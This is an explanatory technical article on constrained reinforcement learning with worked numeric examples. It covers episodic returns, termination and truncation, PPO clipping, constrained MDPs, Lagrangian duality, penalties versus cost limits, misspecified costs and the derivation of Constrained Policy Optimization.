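# Constrained reinforcement learning with safety constraints in episodic tasks

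## Tasks, episodes and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds separately measured costs, such as collisions or harmful outputs, and seeks as much reward as possible while keeping those costs under stated limits. Most of its deep-learning algorithms come from a theory of tasks without a fixed end, where later rewards and costs count less than earlier ones. But researchers often run these algorithms on episodes of fixed length and judge them by the total cost of an episode, which is not exactly the quantity that training optimises.

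Costs and limits are defined using terms from ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of these terms can be illustrated with a robot that must reach a goal in 200 steps without entering hazard zones painted on the floor.

### The decision problem

At every step the robot is in some state, which here consists of its position, heading and speed, the layout of the room, and the number of steps left. It chooses an action, such as a pair of wheel speeds, and enters a new state. This change of state is called a transition, and it may be random. On a slippery floor, for example, the same wheel speeds might move the robot forward nine times in ten and make it spin on the spot the other time. Each transition also has a reward, which in this example is 10 on the step in which the robot reaches the goal and 0 on every other step.

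States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the robot's speed affects where it will be in a moment, its position alone is not a proper state.

A policy π is the rule the robot uses to choose actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning changes the network's parameters θ. Because the state here includes the number of steps left, the robot may act differently in the same spot early and late in a run.

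An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to its end, after which the robot begins again from a new starting state. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode, here 200. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses "finite horizon problem" to mean an episodic task of fixed, known length. If the robot arrives at step 140, the episode can still be treated as 200 steps long. By a standard convention, the robot enters an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives no reward, and stays there for the remaining 60 steps.

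### Adding up the rewards

The return of an episode is the total of its rewards. Beside it stands the discounted sum, which has no last step and multiplies each reward by a power of the discount factor γ, a number below 1:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t \qquad\qquad G^{\gamma}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, with steps counted from zero. The return and the discounted sum can rank behaviour differently. A robot that reaches the goal on its hundredth step has a return of 10, and so does one that reaches it on its two-hundredth and last step. With γ = 0.99, their discounted sums are about 3.70 and 1.35. Discounting scores the later arrival much lower, although the task only requires the robot to arrive by the last step.

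Without discounting, the total reward in a task that never ends can be infinite, which leaves no way to rank policies by their totals. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. Discounting also favours quick results, which designers often want. *Reinforcement Learning* offers another interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the probability that the interaction stops at the next step. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.99 describes a robot that runs for about 100 steps on average, half its actual limit of 200. Raising γ to 0.995 corrects the average, but the model still allows an episode to end at any step, although the robot's episodes always end at step 200.

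If the horizon is finite and individual rewards are bounded, the total reward stays finite, so γ can be set to 1. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* and add that practitioners commonly keep γ below 1 anyway to give more weight to early rewards.

The usual way to score a policy depends on the kind of task. For a continuing task, such as a robot patrolling a building indefinitely, researchers generally use a discounted sum of rewards or the long-run average reward per step. For an episodic task, they use a finite total. In *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which introduced a widely used library of practice tasks, the goal of episodic learning is to maximize the expected total reward per episode. *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments* (2018) gives cooking as an example of a repeated task with a clear finish, where an undiscounted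 total over a fixed horizon may be of interest. It describes most earlier work as assuming discounted reward and an infinite horizon.

### Values and advantages

To improve a policy, a learning algorithm needs to know which actions helped. Three quantities serve this purpose. The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the reward that the robot can expect to collect from state s onwards if it follows policy π. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the robot first takes action a and follows π only afterwards. Their difference is the advantage:

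$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the robot is at a fork with 40 steps left. The short route crosses a hazard zone and gets the robot to the goal in time with probability 0.9. The long route avoids the hazard and succeeds with probability 0.5. The only reward is 10 for arriving, so the undiscounted action values are 9 and 5. The current policy takes the short route with probability 0.25, so the value of the state is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 5 = 6. The advantage of the short route is 9 − 6 = 3, and that of the long route is 5 − 6 = −1. The advantages in any state always average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

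The short route scores higher because the reward doesn't account for hazards. Constrained reinforcement learning accounts for them with a cost separate from the reward.

A learning algorithm has no access to the true action values, so it has to estimate advantages from experience. The simplest estimate is the reward collected after the action minus the state value. If the robot tries the short way, the estimate is 10 − 6 = 4 when it arrives and 0 − 6 = −6 when it fails. A single estimate can be far from the true advantage, but over many tries the estimates average 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, which is correct.

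The data often stop before the episode ends. For this case, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) describes an estimator that sums the discounted observed rewards, adds the discounted estimated value of the last state reached, and subtracts the estimated value of the first state. Using an estimated value in place of unobserved rewards is called bootstrapping.

### How an episode ends

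When a learning algorithm bootstraps, how it should treat the end of an episode depends on why the episode stopped. Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, separates two cases. Termination means that the task is over, so no further reward can be earned and the future value is zero. Truncation means that time ran out on an episode that could have continued, so the algorithm should add an estimate of the final state's value.

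*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a set number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, a crash that would happen just beyond it doesn't count against the car. If the finish line truncates the episode, training favours driving that could continue past it, at some loss of speed over the set laps.

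The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a page of Gymnasium's documentation, treats a time limit as termination if it belongs to the task and as truncation if it is imposed from outside. The robot's 200-step limit is part of its task, since arriving at step 201 is a failure, so it counts as termination. In such a task, the page also requires the agent's observation to include the remaining time. Otherwise, being 150 steps from the deadline would look the same to the agent as being 2 steps from it, even though its prospects are very different.

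An episode is truncated when, for example, trainers reset a patrol robot every 200 steps only to give it fresh starting points. Suppose the robot's last reward was 0, the estimated value of its final state is 6, and γ is 0.99. The correct learning target for that last step is 0 + 0.99 × 6 = 5.94. For the robot with a real deadline, the target is 0, and bootstrapping would wrongly credit it for arriving after the deadline.

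Before version 0.26, the main signal that OpenAI Gym returned at the end of an episode was a single "done" flag, which did not distinguish termination from a time limit. It was common to use that flag to decide whether to bootstrap, a practice the Farama Foundation describes as incorrect. Separate signals are now the convention, and the recent library *Jaxnasium* (2026) follows it. Bootstrapping correctly matters in practice. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, bootstrapped whenever the time limit cut an episode short, and obtained a policy that could hop for at least a million steps.

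Popular benchmarks mix the two kinds of ending. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), episodes with the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid have a default limit of 1,000 steps, and all except HalfCheetah's can also end earlier on a natural terminal condition. The person who sets the problem has to choose whether the 1,000-step limit is part of the task or only part of the training schedule, because the simulator's physics doesn't determine this.

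### From advantages to a better policy

A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and then changes the parameters a little so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so. The direction of the change is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)$$

where the hats mark estimates, i runs over the N steps collected, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the slope with respect to the parameters. No transition probabilities appear. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses; taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the slope because they do not depend on θ.

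The formula gives the right answer for the fork. Let the single parameter be p, the probability of taking the short way, now 0.25. The slope of log p is 1/p, or 4, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p), or −4/3. The formula's average over the two actions is 0.25 × 4 × 3 + 0.75 × (−4/3) × (−1) = 4. The value of the fork is 9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 4p, whose slope is also 4.

Strictly, a batch of data supports only one such step, because the updated policy is no longer the one that produced the data. Discarding the data after one step is wasteful, but Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps on the same data often lead to destructively large policy changes. Their method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), reuses the data with two safeguards.

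One of them is the importance ratio, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old:

$$\rho_i=\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i|s_i)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i|s_i)$$

If an update raises the probability of the short way from 0.25 to 0.40, its ratio is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and each old sample of that action gets a weight of 1.6 because the new policy would choose it 1.6 times as often. The ratio for the long way is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. The average of ratio times advantage, called a surrogate, uses the old policy's data to estimate the new policy's gain. In this example it is 0.25 × 1.6 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.8 × (−1) = 0.6, which matches the rise in the fork's value from 6 to 6.6. The match is exact because the example has only one decision. Over a whole episode, a changed policy also leads the robot into different states. The ratio for one step does not correct for this, so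 the surrogate is reliable only while the two policies remain close.

Clipping is the other safeguard. PPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\!\left(\rho_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. For the short way, with ratio 1.6 and advantage 3, the unclipped term is 4.8 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 3 = 3.6. The minimum is 3.6. Once the probability passes 0.30, raising it further adds nothing to this term, and the incentive to continue disappears. A change for the worse gets no such protection. If the probability of the short way fell to 0.125, the ratio would be 0.5, the unclipped term 1.5 and the clipped term 2.4; the minimum keeps the 1.5, so the loss counts in full and the gradient pushes the probability back up.

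None of this keeps the probability at 0.30, because one network is used for every state, and an update made for other states can move the ratio well outside the range. Trust-region methods, which are related to PPO and predate it, limit the distance between the two policies directly.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy received 0 and the best result 1. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because of one task, HalfCheetah, where training ended far below the random policy. With the clipping parameter ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the averages were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. Twenty-one runs per setting are too few to show much about the best ε, especially since they chose it on the same tasks, but the gap between clipping and no clipping is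 unlikely to be due to chance. They scored each run by its average undiscounted total reward over the last 100 episodes, although the advantage estimates used in training included a discount factor.

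## Reward and constraints as separate quantities

In the example of the robot at the fork, the reward did not account for the hazard zone on the short route. Suppose that each crossing of the zone has a cost of 1, separate from the reward, and that the designer allows an average of at most 0.25 crossings per episode. A policy that takes the short route with probability p has an expected return of 5 + 4p from the fork and an expected cost of p. The highest expected return within the limit is 6, at p = 0.25.

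### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book as being about a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) define the episodic version in *e-COP*. Each cost function $C_i$ assigns a number to every transition, just as the reward function does, and has a limit $d_i$. The expected episodic cost of a policy is

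$$J_{C_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} C_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

where the average runs over starting states, the policy's random choices and the environment's random responses. The feasible set contains every policy that meets all the limits, and the constrained optimum is the feasible policy with the highest expected return J:

$$\Pi_C=\{\pi:\ J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{for every } i\}\qquad\qquad \pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_C}J(\pi)$$

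Reward does not affect which policies are feasible. A policy with ten times the return of any other is still ruled out if its expected cost is slightly over a limit. If a robot has one limit on steps in hazard zones and another on collisions with furniture, it must meet both, and avoiding every collision doesn't make up for too many steps in hazard zones.

The definition also works with discounted sums or long-run averages in place of episode totals. Ray, Achiam and Amodei list all three in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, along with other kinds of constraint, such as a limit on the probability of a costly episode. Their paper proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for research on safe exploration. It also introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* tasks (2019), in which simulated robots receive separate reward and cost signals. Some researchers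 instead write constraints as extra rewards that must reach a minimum, a form that can be converted to the other by reversing the signs.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but adding a limit can make randomness necessary. At the fork, for example, always taking the short route breaks the limit, and never taking it gives up return that the limit allows. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a discounted problem with M constraints and at least one feasible policy has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one constraint, that policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

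In an ordinary MDP, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the robot has reached. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates this principle. The cost the robot may incur in one state depends on the cost it would have incurred in states it did not reach.

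### A limit compared with a penalty

The usual alternative to a limit on cost is a penalty for cost, which the designer subtracts from the reward. In a one-step example with a limit, action A gives reward 1 and cost 0, action B gives reward 3 and cost 2, and expected cost can be at most 1. A policy that chooses B with probability q has expected return 1 + 2q and expected cost 2q. The limit requires q to be at most 0.5, so the optimal policy chooses each action half the time, with expected return 2 and expected cost 1.

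If we drop the limit and instead subtract w times the cost from the reward, a policy's score becomes 1 + 2q(1 − w).

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even mix | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

For any weight below 1, always choosing B scores best, but it incurs twice the permitted cost. For any weight above 1, always choosing A scores best, but it earns only half the return achievable within the cost limit. At exactly 1, every mix of A and B scores the same, so the score doesn't distinguish the even mix from the others. Tuning the weight more finely doesn't help, because the best policy switches abruptly from always B to always A at 1.

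Fixed weights remain common. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) consider methods that add a robustness term to the training objective to help policies withstand disturbed observations. Researchers typically try several weights for this term, pick one, and keep it fixed throughout training.

### The Lagrangian and its multipliers

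The Lagrangian combines the return and the constraints in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\left(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\right),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the weight on one constraint. If the multipliers are fixed, the limits contribute only a constant to the Lagrangian, so maximising it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is r minus the weighted costs. A fixed penalty is therefore a fixed multiplier, which is how Andam and colleagues reinterpret the fixed weights in robust training. Practical algorithms instead raise a multiplier while its cost is over the limit and lower it while the cost is under.

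The Lagrangian encodes the limits when $\mathcal{L}$ is minimized over nonnegative multipliers for a fixed policy. If the policy breaks a limit, raising the corresponding multiplier without bound pushes $\mathcal{L}$ towards minus infinity. If the policy meets every limit, setting the multipliers to zero minimizes $\mathcal{L}$ and leaves only the return. The policy with the highest minimized value is therefore the constrained optimum, and its return is P*.

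The dual problem reverses the order. The multipliers come first, and the policy is then the best response to them:

$$d(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)\qquad\qquad D^{*}=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}d(\lambda)$$

The value d(λ) is never below P*, because the constrained optimum is always one of the available policies. The difference D* − P* is the duality gap.

In the one-step example, $\mathcal{L}$ is 1 + 2q − λ(2q − 1). The best response is B for λ up to 1, with value 3 − λ, and A for larger λ, with value 1 + λ. This value is lowest at λ = 1, where it is 2. The even mix also has a return of 2, so the duality gap is zero. The minimizing λ is also the rate at which the best return rises with the cost limit. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 allows q = 0.55 and a return of 2.1, so the return rises by the same 0.1 as the limit.

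In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that the duality gap is zero for a broad class of problems. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). They use discounted sums of rewards and costs over an infinite horizon, and allow policies to assign any probabilities to the actions in each state. The result isn't obvious, because the return is not a concave function of those probabilities, and non-concave problems often have a gap.

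The proof represents each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each combination of state and action. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are a weighted average of theirs. Returns and costs are linear in these shares, so the third policy's return and costs are weighted averages of theirs with the same weights. The best attainable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limits, which together with Slater's condition implies that the duality gap is zero. Altman uses occupation measures to turn a CMDP into a linear program.

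Without mixing, there can be a duality gap. If the policy in the one-step example had to be deterministic, the best feasible choice would be A, with return 1, but the dual value would still be 2. The theorem covers discounted sums, but mixing also works for totals over H steps if the policy may depend on the time step. Altman (1998) had already studied the Lagrangian for expected total cost, which includes discounted cost as a special case.

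A neural network can't represent every policy. If it can come within ε of any policy in every state, Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value falls short of P* by at most

$$\left(B_0+\|\lambda\|_1 B\right)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ and B bound the sizes of the rewards and costs, and $\|\lambda\|_1$ is the sum of the best multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem. With γ = 0.99, the last factor is 100ε. They concede that most networks in use don't meet the condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

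Uncertainty about the environment can also cause a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities are not known exactly and the gap is nonzero. The gap disappears if the range of possible probabilities shrinks to a single known value.

### From the best multiplier to a usable policy

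When the duality gap is zero, the dual problem gives the correct return but may not give a feasible policy. In the one-step example, solving it gives the correct multiplier, λ = 1, and the correct value, 2. But at λ = 1 every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including the one that always chooses B and reaches twice the limit. The even mix is also a maximiser, but the multiplier doesn't distinguish it from the others.

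*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the four researchers who proved the 2019 theorem, describes this problem using a monitoring task with no fixed end. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a neutral zone between them. From the neutral zone it can enter either region, and from a region it can stay or go back. If it chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which is optimal.

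No fixed set of weights makes this policy the unique optimum. Let each step in the neutral zone give a reward of 1 and each step in a region give that region's weight. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the neutral zone whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays in that region forever. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies tie.

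For any fixed Lagrange multipliers, the problem is an ordinary MDP and so has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained optimum must be random, it therefore ties with at least one deterministic policy at the best multipliers. If only one policy is optimal at the best multipliers, that policy is the constrained optimum.

Adjusting the multiplier during training doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose λ starts at 0.9 in the one-step example and rises or falls after each episode by 0.2 times the amount by which the cost is over or under the limit. At 0.9 the best response is B, which is over the limit by 1, so λ rises to 1.1. The best response is then A, which is under the limit by 1, so λ falls back to 0.9. The policy alternates between A and B indefinitely. Its average cost is 1 and its average return is 2, as required, but a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy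 gets one that always chooses A or one that always chooses B.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, continuing to update the multipliers in this way satisfies the constraints in the long run, with nearly optimal reward. They therefore keep updating the multipliers after training and add the current values to the policy's state. They tested this on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements. The guarantee applies to long runs and provides little assurance for a single episode of 200 steps.

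Another remedy is to pick a policy at random from those produced during training, which gives the even mix in the one-step example. This requires storing many networks, because averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour. Oscillation is also a problem outside such small examples. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, describes unstable oscillation and weak constraint satisfaction as frequent faults of Lagrangian and penalty methods.

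### Could a single reward do the same?

One objection is that separate cost functions are unnecessary. Ray and colleagues cite the reward hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, that reward functions can describe "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". A designer who wants fewer hazard crossings could penalise them in the reward. In many problems, setting the penalty to the optimal Lagrange multiplier makes the constrained optimum the only policy that maximises the penalised reward.

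The one-step example is an exception, but the objector can repair the penalty by applying it only to expected cost above the limit. The score is then 1 + 2q − w·max(0, 2q − 1). With w = 2, the score rises to 2 at the even mix and falls beyond it, and the even mix scores highest for any weight above 1. Agnihotri and colleagues use a penalty of this form as a step towards their algorithm. However, an environment can't give this score as an ordinary reward at each step, because it depends on the policy's average cost over many episodes. Computing it also requires a limit and a separate measurement of cost, so the repaired penalty still treats reward and cost as separate quantities, which the objector wanted to avoid.

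The objector might also ask why anyone would want a robot that chooses randomly between a safe and an unsafe action. This is a reasonable objection to limits on averages, but a different kind of constraint might address it better than a penalty would.

Even when a suitable weight exists, the designer has to find it, and its value depends on transition probabilities that the designer usually doesn't know. Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can check before training whether a given penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. They add that a fixed penalty doesn't account for safety during training. A constraint improves safety during training only if the learning algorithm keeps costs within the limit as it explores, and the definition of a CMDP doesn't supply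 such an algorithm.

### Why a limit may be easier to state

Ray and colleagues also appeal to engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it out of circumstances that lead to harm, a requirement that a constraint expresses directly. The claim that constraints make safety requirements easier to state rests on three premises: a designer can understand the unit of a limit, the limit stays valid when the reward changes, and the cost function captures the harm.

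In a test problem from Paternain and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid to a goal by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. Because the limit is a probability, people who know nothing about reinforcement learning can discuss whether a 1% chance of crossing the unsafe bridge is acceptable. A penalty for crossing is not open to the same discussion, because the size it needs depends on the length of the detour and not on how dangerous the bridge is. The agent loses 1 point of reward for each step before it reaches the goal, so if the safe route were eight steps longer, the penalty would begin to work at 8 points, ignoring discounting.

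Other units are harder to interpret. In Safety Gym, the default cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for any other step, so a limit caps the number of unsafe steps. But Ray and colleagues' experiments combine all kinds of unsafe interaction into one cost, so a limit of 25 treats 25 steps in a painted hazard zone as equivalent to 25 steps in contact with fragile vases. For generative models, Agnihotri and colleagues suggest a threshold on an automatic safety score. A threshold of 0.3 means little until someone has looked at the outputs that receive that score. The premise is sound for counts and probabilities of recognisable events, but a designer who uses a learned score has to establish what its values mean.

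The one-step example supports the premise that a limit still works when the reward changes. Multiplying both rewards by 10 leaves the even mix optimal under the limit of 1, but raises the critical penalty weight from 1 to 10. A weight of 5, which used to favour A, now favours B. Ray and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that a learned cost function will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

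Even when a limit keeps its meaning in a new task, its value may need to change. A hospital might accept more scraped walls from a robot that carries a defibrillator than from one that carries laundry. Episode length also matters, because doubling it without changing the limit halves the permitted rate of unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer, and that the limit marks this point. This argument fits noise or heat better than collisions with people, where preventing each collision matters. If extra cost brings extra reward, a constrained optimum will use the whole allowance, as the even mix does.

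### Badly specified costs and impossible limits

The premise that the cost function captures the harm is the weakest of the three, because separating cost from reward does not make it true. In the easier constrained version of Safety Gym's navigation task, each scene contains a vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost. A policy that hits the vase in every episode but avoids the hazard zones has zero cost and is feasible under any limit.

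Optimisation can make such an omission worse. If the one-step example gains an action C with reward 3, a recorded cost of 0 and a true harm of 2, the constrained optimum is always C. Lowering the limit to zero does not change this, nor does any penalty on the recorded cost. The algorithm selects for high reward among policies with low recorded cost, so it tends to favour policies that cause harms the cost function misses.

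Costs that record the right event can also encourage unsafe behavior. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a hazard zone, it can reduce its total cost by crossing at full speed, which may be more dangerous. If it incurs a cost of 1 for each entry, it can enter once and stay for the rest of the episode at no further cost.

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained reinforcement learning merely shifts the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting a system to behave as its users intend. A designer who can misspecify a reward can also misspecify a cost. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and that separating instructions into things to do and things to avoid may make both easier to learn. Constraints are therefore compatible with work on alignment, but they give no evidence that people make fewer mistakes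 when writing costs than when writing rewards.

A limit can also be impossible to meet. If action A in the original example has a cost of 1.5 instead of 0, every policy has a cost of at least 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the feasible set is empty. Once the multiplier λ passes 4, the best response is always A, which is over the limit by 0.5. An algorithm that adjusts λ will therefore keep raising it, so the reward matters less and less and the dual value falls without bound.

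In a large task, an impossible limit can be hard to tell from poor training, since in both cases the cost stays above the limit while the multiplier grows. One check is to train a policy to minimise cost alone. In this example, that policy would choose A at a cost of 1.5, which would show that the designer has to raise the limit or give the robot a safer action. This check is less conclusive in a larger task, because training may fail to find the policy with the lowest cost.

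## Constrained policy optimisation with discounting

A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, but not how to train one. Most deep-learning algorithms change the policy in small steps. Before each step, they use data from the current policy to predict how the change will affect return and cost. The prediction comes from an identity for discounted sums, so the algorithms use the expected discounted reward $J^{\gamma}(\pi)$ and the expected discounted cost $J_C^{\gamma}(\pi)$, and their derivations apply the limit $d$ to the discounted cost.

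### Predicting the cost of a new policy

Let π be the current policy and π′ a changed one. On any run, the following sum collapses, because every value after the first appears twice with opposite signs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[r_t+\gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V^{\pi}(s_t)\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t-V^{\pi}(s_0)$$

Now average both sides over runs of π′. The right side becomes $J^{\gamma}(\pi')-J^{\gamma}(\pi)$, since both policies begin from the same starting states. On the left, each bracket averages to the advantage of the action that π′ took, measured against π. Grouping the steps by state gives the identity:

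$$J^{\gamma}(\pi')-J^{\gamma}(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\mu^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that π spends in state s, which is the probability that π is in s at step t, weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and summed over all t. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, credit the identity to Kakade and Langford (2002). The identity also holds for cost, with the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}$ in place of the reward advantage, but takes a different form when the horizon is fixed.

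For example, suppose a robot starts at the door of a storeroom. It enters with probability 0.2 and otherwise drives past, which ends the task. One step later, if inside, it speeds with probability 0.2, at a cost of 10, or drives slowly at no cost. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted cost is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.36. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.4, the expected discounted cost rises to 1.44.

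The identity accounts for this rise of 1.08. At the door, entering has an expected discounted cost of 1.8 under the old policy, so the new policy's average cost advantage there is 0.4 × 1.8 − 0.36 = 0.36. In the storeroom, the advantage is 4 − 2 = 2. The new policy reaches the storeroom with discounted weight 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the storeroom adds 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 to the door's 0.36.

But an algorithm doesn't know how often the new policy will reach the storeroom without running it. The usual solution is to replace $\mu^{\pi'}$ with $\mu^{\pi}$, which the existing data describe. This gives a surrogate for the gain in return and one for the new cost:

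$$L(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\qquad\qquad \hat J_C(\pi')=J_C^{\gamma}(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

As in PPO, importance ratios don't correct for changes in which states the policy visits. In the example, the old weight of the storeroom is 0.18, so its contribution falls to 0.36 and the predicted cost is 1.08. With a limit of 1.2, the new policy looks feasible, although its true cost exceeds the limit by 0.24.

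The error shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller. If both probabilities rise only to 0.25, the predicted cost is 0.54 and the true cost about 0.56.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced the algorithm of that name (CPO) as the first general-purpose policy search method for constrained reinforcement learning with guarantees of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". From the current policy $\pi_k$, each update looks for the policy that solves

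$$\max_{\pi}\ L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu^{\pi_k}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)[s]\right]\le\delta$$

The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogates to be useful. It measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which in state s is $\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\left(\pi(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)\right)$. With two actions, raising the probability of one from 0.2 to 0.25 gives a divergence of about 0.007, and raising it to 0.4 gives about 0.10. δ is commonly set to around 0.01.

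A neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution, so CPO simplifies the problem. OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a documentation page from a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, describes the calculation. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the slope of the surrogate return, b the slope of the surrogate cost, and $c=J_C^{\gamma}(\pi_k)-d$ the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit. CPO treats return and cost as linear in x and the KL divergence as quadratic:

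$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta$$

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the divergence. The dual of this problem has only two unknowns however large the network is: a multiplier λ for the cost constraint and a multiplier ν for the trust region. Once CPO has found them, the step is

$$x^{*}=\frac{1}{\nu}H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$$

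This λ applies to only one update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries its multiplier from one update to the next. Inverting H would be impractical because H has 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 parameters. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector.

An example with a two-parameter policy shows how the step depends on the current cost. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.02, which limits the step length to 0.2. Let g = (3, 4) and b = (5, 0).

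| Current cost | Step | Predicted change in return | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 under the limit | (0.12, 0.16) | +1.00 | +0.6 |
| At the limit | (0, 0.20) | +0.80 | 0 |
| 0.8 over the limit | (−0.16, 0.12) | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 over the limit | (−0.20, 0) | −0.60 | −1.0 |

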